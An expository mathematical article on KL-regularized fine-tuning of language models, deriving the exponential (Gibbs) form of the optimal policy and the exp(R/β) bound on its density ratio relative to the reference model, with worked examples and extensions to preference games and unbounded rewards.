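# Why the KL-regularized optimal policy is always covered by its reference model

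## The objective, the reference model and what it means to cover a policy

KL-regularized fine-tuning is the usual mathematical model of how developers adjust a language model after its initial training. The developer wants responses that earn a higher reward, a numerical measure of quality, but also wants the adjusted model to stay close to the starting model. The objective therefore includes a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If rewards are bounded, the best policy under this objective raises the probability of any response by at most a fixed factor over the starting model. The starting model therefore "covers" the best policy, so its samples carry information about every response that the best policy favours.

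### The penalized objective

A language model receives a prompt x and returns a response a with probability π(a|x). Reinforcement learning calls π a policy. A response is a long string of tokens (words or pieces of words), but *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole string as one action, as does much of the theory. The problem is then a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. A prompt is drawn at random, the model samples a response from π, the response receives a reward r(x,a), and nothing carries over to the next prompt. The set of responses is finite but extremely large.

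Fine-tuning starts from a fixed policy, the reference policy π_ref, usually the model after supervised training on example responses. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(x,a)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. The KL coefficient β is the price of one unit of divergence; many papers write η for 1/β. The reward range R is the largest reward minus the smallest reward available for a prompt.

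For a single prompt, the KL divergence is the average, under π, of the logarithm of the density ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x):

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a|x) ln[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)], summed over responses a.

Suppose there are only two responses. The reference policy gives each probability 0.5, and a new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The density ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, and the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37. If the first response has reward 1 and the second has reward 0, the new policy raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.18, so J rises from 0.5 to about 0.72. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, so J falls to 0.16 and the reference policy is better.

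The order of the two arguments matters. KL(π‖π_ref) is called reverse KL and averages over responses from the policy under training. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference policy's responses and comes to 0.51 in the same example. Reverse KL is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that π_ref never produces. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* that forward KL can stay finite in that case. From here on, "KL" without an adjective means reverse KL.

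### Learning the reward from ratings or comparisons

If the developer knew r exactly, fine-tuning would be a pure optimization problem, but the developer has to estimate r from feedback on a limited set of responses. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of feedback. In the first, absolute rating, people or automatic checkers score each response. For example, NVIDIA's HelpSteer project asked labelers to score helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, while responses to mathematics problems with known answers can be scored 0 or 1. The learner then picks the reward function with the smallest squared error on the scores from a class of candidates.

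The other kind of feedback is a choice between two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model links such choices to rewards by assuming that a beats b with probability

exp(r(x,a)) / [exp(r(x,a)) + exp(r(x,b))],

which depends only on the difference r(x,a) − r(x,b). Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The learner picks the reward function under which the observed choices are most probable (maximum likelihood).

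Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes no choice probability, so comparisons can determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, as Song and colleagues note. This ambiguity is harmless because the constant changes J by the same amount for every policy. Large reward gaps are harder to estimate. Widening a gap from 5 to 6 raises the winning probability only from 99.3% to 99.8%, so the learner needs many comparisons to detect the difference. Sample counts for Bradley-Terry feedback therefore tend to contain a factor exponential in the size of the rewards. This factor comes from the comparison format and is present for any β.

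The model also rules out cyclic preferences, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also analyses a more general model that assigns a winning probability to each pair directly, without assuming an underlying reward.

### Loss, sample complexity and regret

The optimal policy π* maximizes J. The regularized loss of a learned policy π̂ is J(π*) − J(π̂), and π̂ is ε-optimal if this loss is at most ε. Sample complexity is the number of samples n that a method needs to produce an ε-optimal policy with high probability. A loss that falls like 1/√n gives a sample complexity of order 1/ε², while a loss that falls like 1/n gives one of order 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, these are 10,000 and 100 samples, ignoring constant factors. The KL penalty makes the faster rate possible. Because the loss is defined by the penalized objective,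 a policy can have almost no regularized loss at a large β and still earn little reward.

When the learner collects feedback in rounds and can change its policy between them, its regret is the sum of its losses over T rounds. Regret is of order √T if the loss in round t is of order 1/√t, but only of order log T if the loss is of order 1/t.

In the offline setting, the data are fixed in advance. In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) make the common simplifying assumption that the responses in the data were generated by the same π_ref that appears in the penalty. Real preference data often come from other models, and then a policy can be close to π_ref without being covered by the data.

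### From error on the data to error under a new policy

An estimated reward r̂ is accurate where the data are, and the fine-tuned policy may go elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues (2024) retrace the standard argument for how much this costs. Let π̂ maximize the objective with r̂ in place of r. On that estimated objective π̂ does at least as well as π*, which leaves

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r].

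Both averages run over policies that did not generate the data. The density ratio converts them into averages over policies that did. For any policy π,

E_π|r̂ − r| = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · |r̂ − r|],

where E_ref is the average over responses from π_ref. A response that the new policy gives a thousand times as often as the reference policy has its error counted a thousand times over. If no ratio exceeds C, the loss is at most 2C times the average error on reference data. The root-mean-square error on reference data shrinks like 1/√n, so the loss is of order C/√n and the sample complexity of order C²/ε². The argument is crude, in that the penalty cancels out of it altogether. But it shows where coverage enters, and why a large C is expensive.

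### Four notions of coverage

Papers use "coverage" (or "concentrability") for conditions of very different strength. The weakest is shared support, which means π gives positive probability only to responses that π_ref can also produce. A finite KL divergence guarantees this. Language models almost always meet this condition, because they normally sample each token from a softmax, which gives every token in the vocabulary positive probability. Even a response with reference probability 10⁻²⁰ is in the support, though it will almost certainly never appear in a dataset.

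A bound on the largest density ratio is much more demanding. The coverage coefficient of π is the maximum of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over prompts and responses, with 0/0 counted as 0. Single-policy coverage requires this coefficient to be at most some finite C for π* alone. All-policy (or "global") coverage requires it for every policy, including those that always return one particular response, so π_ref must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, C would have to be at least about 10⁴⁷⁰. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Rashidinejad and colleagues with a proof that a finite single-policy coefficient is necessary and sufficient for offline learning: if it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data. That theorem concerns unpenalized reward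 and problems where one action's reward gives no information about another's.

One can also bound an average of the ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use E_π[π/π_ref], which equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence in its usual normalization (theirs carries a factor of ½, so they write 1 + 2χ²). The average can be far smaller than the maximum, and it is enough to transfer accuracy, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

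E_π|r̂ − r| ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(E_ref[(r̂ − r)²]).

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses this square root as its coverage coefficient and splits it into two factors, one for the change of policy and one for a change in the prompts. The other definitions hold the prompts fixed.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. It is never more than ln(1 + χ²), which is never more than the logarithm of the largest ratio, but a small KL divergence does not by itself keep χ² or the largest ratio small. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy with KL divergence κ can have a density ratio as large as exp(κ/π(a|x)) on a response a, which is enormous when π(a|x) is small. The 0.9/0.1 policy from before can be compared with one that copies π_ref 99% of the time and otherwise returns a single response of reference probability 10⁻²⁰. This second policy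 has a KL divergence of only about 0.4, but its largest ratio is about 10¹⁸.

| Measure | 0.9/0.1 policy | Odd-response policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared support | yes | yes |
| KL divergence | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Average ratio, 1 + χ² | 1.64 | about 10¹⁶ |
| Largest ratio | 1.8 | about 10¹⁸ |

The two policies are nearly the same distance from their reference in KL, but reference data are a good guide to the first and useless for the odd response of the second. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the whole tail of the ratio with a coverage profile, which is the probability, under the policy to be covered, that the ratio is at least N. For the odd-response policy, the profile is 0.01 at every N from 2 up to about 10¹⁸. The profile matters for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward, because a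 response whose ratio is far above N will rarely be among the draws. Chen and colleagues prove that the profile is at most KL/ln(N/e), and the odd-response policy's profile almost equals that bound at N = 10¹⁸.

Coverage of a reward class, the remaining notion, does not compare policies at all. It asks whether two candidate reward functions that agree on reference data must also agree on a given response. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, measure this by

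D²(x,a) = the largest value of (g(x,a) − h(x,a))² / E_ref[(g − h)²] over pairs g, h in the class.

If the true reward and the estimate both belong to the class, the squared error on any response is at most D²(x,a) times the mean squared error on reference data. So if D² is small everywhere, a small error on the reference data guarantees a small error everywhere. For comparison data, the definition first removes the constant that comparisons cannot determine.

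Neither D² nor the density ratio bounds the other. Suppose a response has reference probability one in a million, and every function in the class gives it the same reward as some very common response. Data on the common response then determine the rare one's reward, so D² is close to 1, while a policy that always returns the rare response has a density ratio of a million. Conversely, suppose there is one prompt with A responses whose rewards are unrelated, and the policy equals π_ref. Every density ratio is 1, but D² is 1/π_ref(a|x), which averages to exactly A under the policy because the learner has A separate rewards to estimate. A richer class can only raise D², so this notion helps less with a flexible neural reward model than with a linear one, and it helps only if the true reward lies in the class.

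### The optimum without the penalty

When β = 0, J is the expected reward, which is maximized only when π puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses. If there is a unique best response a*, the optimal policy always returns it, and its density ratio there is 1/π_ref(a*|x). This ratio has no general upper bound. If a* is 200 tokens long and the reference policy gives each token probability one half, the ratio is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Wu and colleagues also contrast the regularized and unregularized settings, noting that without the KL term the optimal policies are typically deterministic and the ratio between two of them can be infinite.

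The problem is worse when the reward is estimated, because the unpenalized optimum puts all its probability on the response with the highest estimated reward. That response often has little or no data behind it, which is where large overestimates are most likely. With a positive β, the optimal policy is instead π_ref reweighted by the exponential of reward divided by β.

### A running example: one good response in a thousand

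Suppose that for a single prompt, such as a hard mathematics problem, good responses earn reward 1 and all others earn 0, so R = 1. The reference policy π_ref gives the good responses a total probability of p = 0.001. A thousand samples from π_ref contain one good response on average, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none.

Consider the policy that returns only good responses, in the same proportions as π_ref. Its density ratio is 1,000 on every good response, so its average ratio is also 1,000, and its KL divergence is ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. In the crude bound above, C = 1,000 multiplies the sample complexity by a million. The policy's objective value is 1 − 6.9β, compared with 0.001 for π_ref, so it improves on π_ref only when β is below about 0.145.

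At β = 0 this policy ties with every other policy that returns only good responses, because they all have the same expected reward. One of them might always give the same good response, of reference probability 10⁻⁹, with a density ratio of a billion and a KL divergence of 20.7. For any positive β, the policy with ratio 1,000 scores higher on the objective than this one.

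## The form of the optimal policy and the bound on its density ratio

Rewriting the objective shows why the policy that maximizes J is an exponential reweighting of π_ref, and the bound on its density ratio then follows in two lines. J is an average over prompts, and a policy can set its response probabilities for each prompt separately, so the derivation treats one prompt at a time. The formulas below omit the prompt x, and their sums are over responses.

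### Deriving the optimum

For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)].

Since r(a) = β ln exp(r(a)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / (π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β))].

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the terms π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) summed to 1. In general they sum to

Z = Σ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) = E_ref[exp(r/β)],

and dividing them by Z gives a proper policy,

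π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

Putting Zπ*(a) in place of π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) and taking ln Z out of the sum leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The term V = β ln Z is the soft value of the prompt, and it does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π* is the unique maximizer of J, and the maximum of J is V.

The regularized loss of any policy π follows at once:

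J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

This equality holds whether or not π itself has the exponential form. *PoEM* (2026) uses it to compare fine-tuned models. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extends it to multi-step decisions, where the KL divergence is between distributions over whole trajectories. Finding an ε-optimal policy is then the same as approximating π* to within a KL divergence of ε/β.

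In the earlier example, two responses have rewards of 1 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.5 each. At β = 0.5 the weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and 1, so π* gives the responses probabilities 0.881 and 0.119, and V ≈ 0.717. The 0.9/0.1 policy has a KL divergence of 0.0018 from π* and a loss of 0.0009. For π_ref the divergence is 0.43 and the loss is 0.217, which equals the gap between V and π_ref's value of 0.5.

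The direction of the divergence determines which errors reduce J only slightly. A policy that drops half of the probability mass of π* and keeps the other half in the right proportions has a KL divergence of ln 2 from π*, so its J is only 0.69β lower, or 0.07 at β = 0.1. A policy can therefore lose much of the variety of π* with little reduction in J.

Rearranging the formula for π* gives another way to recognize the optimum:

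r(a) − β ln[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] = V for every response that π_ref can produce.

Under the optimal policy, the reward minus the KL coefficient times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's is the same for every response to a given prompt, so moving a little probability from one response to another does not improve the objective.

π* is the best policy among all probability distributions, but a neural network may be unable to represent it exactly. Maximizing J then gives the policy with the smallest average KL(π‖π*) over prompts among those the network can represent.

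### The Gibbs principle and the Bayesian reading

The result is much older than language models. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) traces it to a theorem in J. Willard Gibbs's 1902 book on statistical mechanics, which is why a policy of this form is called a Gibbs policy. In the physical version, energy stands where −r stands here, and temperature stands in place of β. Statisticians usually cite the result as the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) credits Kullback with the case of a finite set, which is the case that matters for responses of limited length, and Donsker and Varadhan with the general one. For any bounded function h,

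ln E_ref[exp(h)] = max over π of { E_π[h] − KL(π‖π_ref) }.

Setting h = r/β and multiplying by β turns this into V = max J(π). The tutorial applies the formula to a different problem, choosing a probability distribution over predictors to balance their average error on the data against the KL divergence from a distribution fixed in advance. The best choice has the same exponential form as the optimal policy, with the error in place of the negative reward.

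Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π* as a posterior distribution. Subtracting the largest reward from all the others changes neither π* nor any density ratio, so one can assume that every reward is at most 0. Then exp(r(a)/β) lies between 0 and 1, and one can treat it as the probability that response a passes some test. With π_ref as the prior, Bayes' rule gives π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β)/Z as the distribution of a response that has passed. For two responses a and b, the rule is clearest in terms of odds:

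π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Using a small β amounts to treating the reward as very strong evidence. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and an advantage of 1 multiplies them by 22,026.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Reward maximization without the KL term collapses onto a few responses, they point out, whereas methods that minimize a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. The algebra does not decide this, because both descriptions lead to the same π*. But the Bayesian description does suggest a procedure that gives the density ratio a concrete meaning. Draw a response from π_ref and keep it with probability exp((r(a) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the largest reward; otherwise discard it and draw again. This is rejection sampling, and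 the responses that survive follow π* exactly. The average number of draws per surviving response is

1 / E_ref[exp((r − r_max)/β)] = exp(r_max/β)/Z,

which is also the density ratio of π* on the highest-reward responses. So the coverage coefficient of π* is the number of reference samples that this procedure needs, on average, to produce one sample from the optimum when the rewards are known.

### The two-sided bound

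Dividing the formula for π* by π_ref gives

π*(a)/π_ref(a) = exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

The numerator lies between exp(r_min/β) and exp(r_max/β), where r_min is the smallest reward. Z is an average of such numerators, so it lies in the same interval. Hence

exp(−R/β) ≤ π*(a)/π_ref(a) ≤ exp(R/β)

for every response that π_ref can produce. Wu and colleagues state this as a lemma for rewards between 0 and 1, where the limits are exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β), and they draw two consequences from it.

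The lower bound on the density ratio is positive, so π* gives positive probability to exactly the responses that π_ref can produce. Unlike the deterministic optimum at β = 0, π* is random unless π_ref is deterministic.

The same limits hold for the Gibbs policy of any candidate reward f with range R, however wrong f may be, because the proof used only the range of r. This consequence is more useful to a learner than the first, since a developer who fits an estimate r̂ and uses its Gibbs policy π̂ knows the limits before collecting any data, provided r̂ stays within the range. The crude error bound of the previous section needed coverage of both π* and π̂, and exp(R/β) now serves as the constant C for both. Wu and colleagues base their analysis of greedy sampling on this fact.

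Other analyses have had to assume coverage. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) describes all-policy coverage and a weaker assumption that requires coverage only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. Even the weaker assumption is demanding, because those policies can include ones like the earlier odd-response policy. The exponential form of a Gibbs policy guarantees coverage by bounding its density ratio, which can reach that policy's 10¹⁸ only if R/β exceeds 41.

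The density ratio of a given optimal policy cannot come close to both its upper and lower limits. Dividing the largest ratio by the smallest cancels Z and gives exactly exp(R/β). The ratio averages 1 under π_ref, so the largest ratio is at least 1 and the smallest is at most 1. If some response comes close to the upper limit, the smallest ratio must be close to 1, which means π_ref gives nearly all its probability to responses with rewards near the minimum. If some response comes close to the lower limit, π_ref gives nearly all its probability to responses with rewards near the maximum. Two Gibbs policies can differ from each other by a larger factor, up to exp(2R/β), because one candidate reward may be high for a response where the other is low.

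### A sharper bound through the soft value

Because Z = exp(V/β), the ratio also has the form

π*(a)/π_ref(a) = exp((r(a) − V)/β).

The soft value V is thus the reward at which a response is equally likely under the optimal policy and π_ref. Responses with higher rewards are more likely under the optimal policy, and responses with lower rewards are less likely.

How high V lies depends on the reference policy. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so V ≥ E_ref[r]. It follows that

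π*(a)/π_ref(a) ≤ exp((r_max − E_ref[r])/β).

This bound replaces the full range R with the gap between the maximum reward and the reference policy's average reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and π_ref already averages 0.9. At β = 0.1, no response can be more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the optimal policy as under π_ref, while the bound based on the range alone allows a factor of 22,026. If the reference policy nearly always fails, its average reward is close to 0 and the new bound is barely tighter than the old one.

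The bound from Jensen's inequality can also be very loose. If half of the reference model's responses earn a reward of 1 and half earn 0, the bound at β = 0.1 is e⁵ ≈ 148, but the true ratio on the better half is just under 2. The total probability of the best responses can't exceed 1 under the optimal policy, so the ratio on them is at most one over their total probability under the reference model.

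### How far the optimum moves in KL

Averaging the logarithm of the ratio under π* gives the divergence from the reference policy:

KL(π*‖π_ref) = (E_π*[r] − V)/β.

Two arguments bound it, and each is the better one for a different range of β.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) bounds the KL divergence by comparing π* with π_ref, whose KL penalty is zero. Since π* maximizes the objective, E_π*[r] − β KL(π*‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r]. The two average rewards differ by at most R, so KL(π*‖π_ref) is at most R/β.

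For large β one can do better with Hoeffding's lemma. The lemma states that a random variable X with range R satisfies ln E[exp(s(X − E[X]))] ≤ s²R²/8 for every number s. To apply it, turn the Gibbs formula around: π_ref(a) = Zπ*(a) exp(−r(a)/β), so the average of exp(−r/β) under π* is 1/Z. This gives

KL(π*‖π_ref) = ln E_π*[exp(−(r − E_π*[r])/β)] ≤ R²/(8β²).

Together,

KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ min(R/β, R²/(8β²)).

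The second expression is smaller when β is above R/8. For the two equally likely responses from before, at β = 2, the bounds are 0.5 and 0.03125, and the true divergence is 0.0303.

The same lemma, applied under π_ref, limits how much there is to gain from fine-tuning. The loss of the reference policy itself is

V − E_ref[r] ≤ R²/(8β).

Liu proves a counterpart for many-step problems and notes that no data is needed when regularization is very strong. If β is at least R²/(8ε), the reference model is already an ε-optimal policy. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the condition is β ≥ 12.5.

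*PoEM* uses the lemma to compare the Gibbs policies of two rewards. If the rewards differ by at most ε on every response, the range of their difference is at most 2ε, and the KL divergence between the two policies is at most ε²/(2β²). Errors that are constant across responses affect neither the range nor the divergence.

When β is large, KL(π*‖π_ref) is Var/(2β²) to leading order, where Var is the variance of the reward under π_ref, and the expected reward rises by Var/β. Eliminating β gives a gain of about √(2 Var · KL). Korbak and colleagues list the roughly linear relation between reward and √KL that Bai and colleagues observed throughout training as something the Bayesian view has yet to explain. The Gibbs formula gives such a relation close to π_ref, but it would explain the observation only if the policies during training resembled Gibbs policies, and the formula for the optimum gives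 no reason to expect that.

### The running example at β = 0.1

In the running example, good responses earn 1, all others earn 0, and π_ref gives the good ones a total probability of 0.001. At β = 0.1,

Z = 0.001 · e¹⁰ + 0.999 ≈ 22.03 + 1.00 ≈ 23.03.

The density ratio is 22,026/23.03 ≈ 957 for every good response and 1/23.03 ≈ 0.043 for every other response. The optimal policy therefore gives good responses with probability 0.957, up from 0.001 under the reference model.

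| Quantity | Value | Limit from R and β alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio on good responses | 957 | at most 22,026 |
| Ratio on other responses | 0.043 | at least 0.000045 |
| KL(π*‖π_ref) | 6.43 | at most 10 |

The upper bound on the ratio is too high by a factor of Z ≈ 23. Refining the bound with Jensen's inequality lowers it only to 21,807, because the reference policy's average reward is just 0.001. The two ratios differ by a factor of 22,026, as they must.

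The ratio would nearly reach the bound if good responses were rarer, but fine-tuning at this β would then achieve less. With a reference probability of one in a million, Z falls to 1.02, the ratio rises to 21,552, and the optimal policy gives a good response only 2.2% of the time.

The soft value is 0.1 · ln 23.03 ≈ 0.314, and we can compare the other policies in the example using the identity for the loss. The policy that returns only good responses, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.957) ≈ 0.044 from π* and so a loss of 0.004. The policy that always gives the same good response, of reference probability 10⁻⁹, has a loss of 1.39, which is higher than π_ref's loss of 0.313 even though all its responses are good.

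### Why response length drops out

The bound does not depend on the length of a response. If the model receives a single reward at the end, and rewards span a range R, the optimal policy makes the whole response at most exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the maximum factor is 22,026, which is about 1.05 per token when spread evenly over 200 tokens. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy has no such bound.

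One can follow this token by token. Let V(h) be the soft value after the model has written the beginning h of a response, which is β times the log of the average of exp(r/β) over the ways in which π_ref might continue. The optimal policy then changes the probability of the next token t by the factor

exp((V(ht) − V(h))/β).

Multiplying these factors along the response cancels every intermediate value and leaves exp((r(a) − V)/β) again, where r(a) is the final reward and V is the soft value at the start.

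The cancellation does not hold in more general problems. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a minimal example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards 1 and 0 until the process stops at a random time. The reference policy picks each action half the time, and the optimal policy picks the rewarded one with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)). A run consisting of N rewarded choices is (2p)^N times likelier under the optimal policy. At β = 1, this factor is about 2,000 for N = 20 and about 3 · 10¹⁶ for N = 100, and it has no upper limit because the total reward is unbounded. Scoring every token separately would cause a milder form of the same problem. With rewards between 0 and 1 for each of 200 tokens, the total has a range of 200, and the bound becomes exp(200/β).

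When the environment determines the next state by chance, the soft value after a step can differ from its expected value, and these differences accumulate in the log of the density ratio. This doesn't happen in text generation, where the current text and the appended token fully determine the next state. For the general case, the same work proves a weaker form of coverage, in which an event of probability q under the optimal policy has a reference probability of at least exp(−2.75H/β) · q^(1+6H/β), where H is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. With H/β = 1, an event that the optimal policy produces half the time has a reference probability of at least about 0.0005. The guarantee is weaker for rarer events because q^(1+6H/β) shrinks faster than q.

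### Preferences without a reward

The bound survives even when no reward function exists. Write P(a ≻ b) for the probability that response a beats response b under the general preference model. There may be no response that beats every other with a probability above one half, as *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) points out, so "the best response" has no obvious meaning. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces it with the equilibrium of a game. Two policies each produce a response to the same prompt, and the payoff to the first is

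P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β KL(π₁‖π_ref) + β KL(π₂‖π_ref).

Each player's objective rewards winning the comparison and penalizes moving away from the reference policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and both players use the same policy π_N in it.

To find its form, Wu and colleagues hold the opponent fixed at π_N. The opponent's penalty is then a constant, and the first player faces the ordinary KL-regularized objective with the reward

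r_N(a) = P(a ≻ π_N),

the probability that response a beats a random response from π_N. The player's best reply is the Gibbs policy of that reward, and in equilibrium the best reply is π_N itself:

π_N(a) = π_ref(a) exp(P(a ≻ π_N)/β) / Z_N.

Because π_N appears on both sides of this equation, the equilibrium satisfies it but can't be computed directly from it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) expresses the same condition in log probabilities. Up to a constant, the equilibrium's log probabilities equal the reference policy's log probabilities plus 1/β times the win probabilities.

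The density-ratio bound follows from the form of the optimal policy alone. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the range of r_N is at most 1, and every ratio lies between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) derives the upper limit from the fact that the normalizer Z_N is at least 1. The reward version has to assume a bounded reward, but here the payoff is bounded because it is a probability. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) finds that in conversations of several turns, too, any equilibrium has the same support as the reference policy.

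Uniqueness also follows from the exponential form. Suppose v and w both satisfy the equilibrium condition, and let d(a) = v(a) − w(a). Taking logarithms of the two conditions gives

KL(v‖w) + KL(w‖v) = (1/β) Σ d(a) d(b) P(a ≻ b), summed over a and b.

Since P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ a) = 1, pairing the (a, b) term with the (b, a) term shows that the double sum equals half the square of Σ d(a), which is zero because v and w both sum to 1. Both divergences must then be zero, so v = w.

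The equilibrium can stay much closer to the reference model than the reward-based optimum does at the same β. Suppose that in the running example a good response always beats a bad one, any other comparison is a coin toss, and s is the total probability of good responses under π_N. A good response then wins with probability 1 − s/2 and a bad one with probability (1 − s)/2, so the difference is one half for any s. At β = 0.1 the equilibrium therefore multiplies the odds of a good response by e⁵ ≈ 148 instead of e¹⁰. Good responses reach a probability of 0.13, compared with 0.957 under the reward-based optimum, and the density ratio is 129. The same β is a heavier penalty in this game because the winning margin between good and bad responses is half the difference in their rewards.

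### Responses that the reference policy never gives

The Gibbs formula multiplies reference probabilities, so a response with π_ref(a) = 0 has π*(a) = 0 no matter how high its reward, just as no evidence can raise a Bayesian prior of zero. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that any policy that gives such a response positive probability has an objective value of minus infinity, and that a Gibbs policy with a bounded reward always gives it zero probability.

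Language models rarely assign a response a probability of exactly zero, but the bound also keeps tiny probabilities small unless β is very small. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, a response with reference probability 10⁻²⁰ has probability at most about 2 · 10⁻¹⁶ under π*. π* could produce it half the time only if β were below about 0.022. If that response is the only correct proof of a theorem, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 will almost never produce it, even though π_ref covers the policy well. Coverage only compares π* with π_ref, so it can hold because π* leaves out the responses that π_ref lacks.

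Adding more reference models to the penalty can shrink the set of responses the optimal policy can produce. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* solves the objective whose penalty is a weighted average of the KL divergences from several reference policies. The optimum is again a Gibbs policy, but its base is the weighted geometric mean of the reference policies, which is the product of π_i(a)^α_i over the models i, rescaled to sum to 1, where the weights α_i add up to 1. If any reference model gives a response zero probability, the product is zero, so the optimal policy can produce only responses that every reference model can produce. The ratio bound holds relative to this geometric mean. A developer who wants to keep every response that at least one model can produce could instead penalize the divergence from a mixture, which picks one of the models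 at random for each response.

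## What the bound requires: bounded rewards and the right divergence

The density ratio is at most exp(R/β) when rewards have a finite range R, β is above 0, the penalty is the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model, KL(π‖π_ref), and the policy is the exact optimum of the objective. If rewards are unbounded, the largest ratio can be infinite, although π_ref may still cover the optimum on average. With a different divergence, the optimum takes another form, and its density ratio may have a much smaller upper bound or none.

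### Rewards without an upper limit

Many reward models can output a number of any size. With finitely many responses, R is still finite, but it may be so large that the bound exp(R/β) is too loose to be useful. Treating the reward of a random response from π_ref as an unbounded random variable, and asking how quickly high rewards become rare, is then more informative. Low rewards are not a problem, because the bound from Jensen's inequality, exp((r_max − E_ref[r])/β), does not involve the smallest reward, and the derivation of π* needs little more than a finite normalizer Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)].

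Suppose the reward is Gaussian under π_ref, with mean μ and variance σ². Then Z = exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and

π*(a)/π_ref(a) = exp((r(a) − μ)/β − σ²/(2β²)),

which has no upper limit. Under π* the reward is again Gaussian with variance σ², but its mean is μ + σ²/β. It follows that

KL(π*‖π_ref) = σ²/(2β²) and E_ref[(π*/π_ref)²] = exp(σ²/β²).

The mean squared ratio equals 1 + χ², so the average error under π* is at most exp(σ²/(2β²)) times the root-mean-square error on reference data. At β = σ this factor is 1.65, and only about one response in 50,000 from π* has a ratio above 100. The reference model still covers π* on average, but coverage worsens faster as β shrinks than in the bounded case, because the exponent grows with 1/β² instead of 1/β. At β = σ/10 the factor is about 5 · 10²¹.

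A finite set of responses behaves similarly. If π_ref is uniform over 10⁴⁷⁰ responses with independent Gaussian rewards, the highest reward is about 46σ above the mean. At β = σ, the density ratio π*/π_ref for that response is about 10²⁰, while the average ratio under π* is only 2.7.

When rewards are bounded, the limit of exp(R/β) also applies to the Gibbs policy of a learner's wrong reward estimate. A Gaussian true reward gives no such guarantee, because the estimate can have a heavier tail than the true reward.

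### Exponential and heavier tails

Now suppose the reward of a reference response is exponentially distributed with mean m, so it exceeds t with probability exp(−t/m). Then Z = 1/(1 − m/β) when β is above m, and Z is infinite otherwise. When Z is infinite, no policy is optimal. If the reward is capped at c, the optimal policy for the capped reward achieves an objective value of β ln E_ref[exp(min(r,c)/β)], and it does at least as well on the original reward. This value grows without bound as c increases, so the original objective has no maximum.

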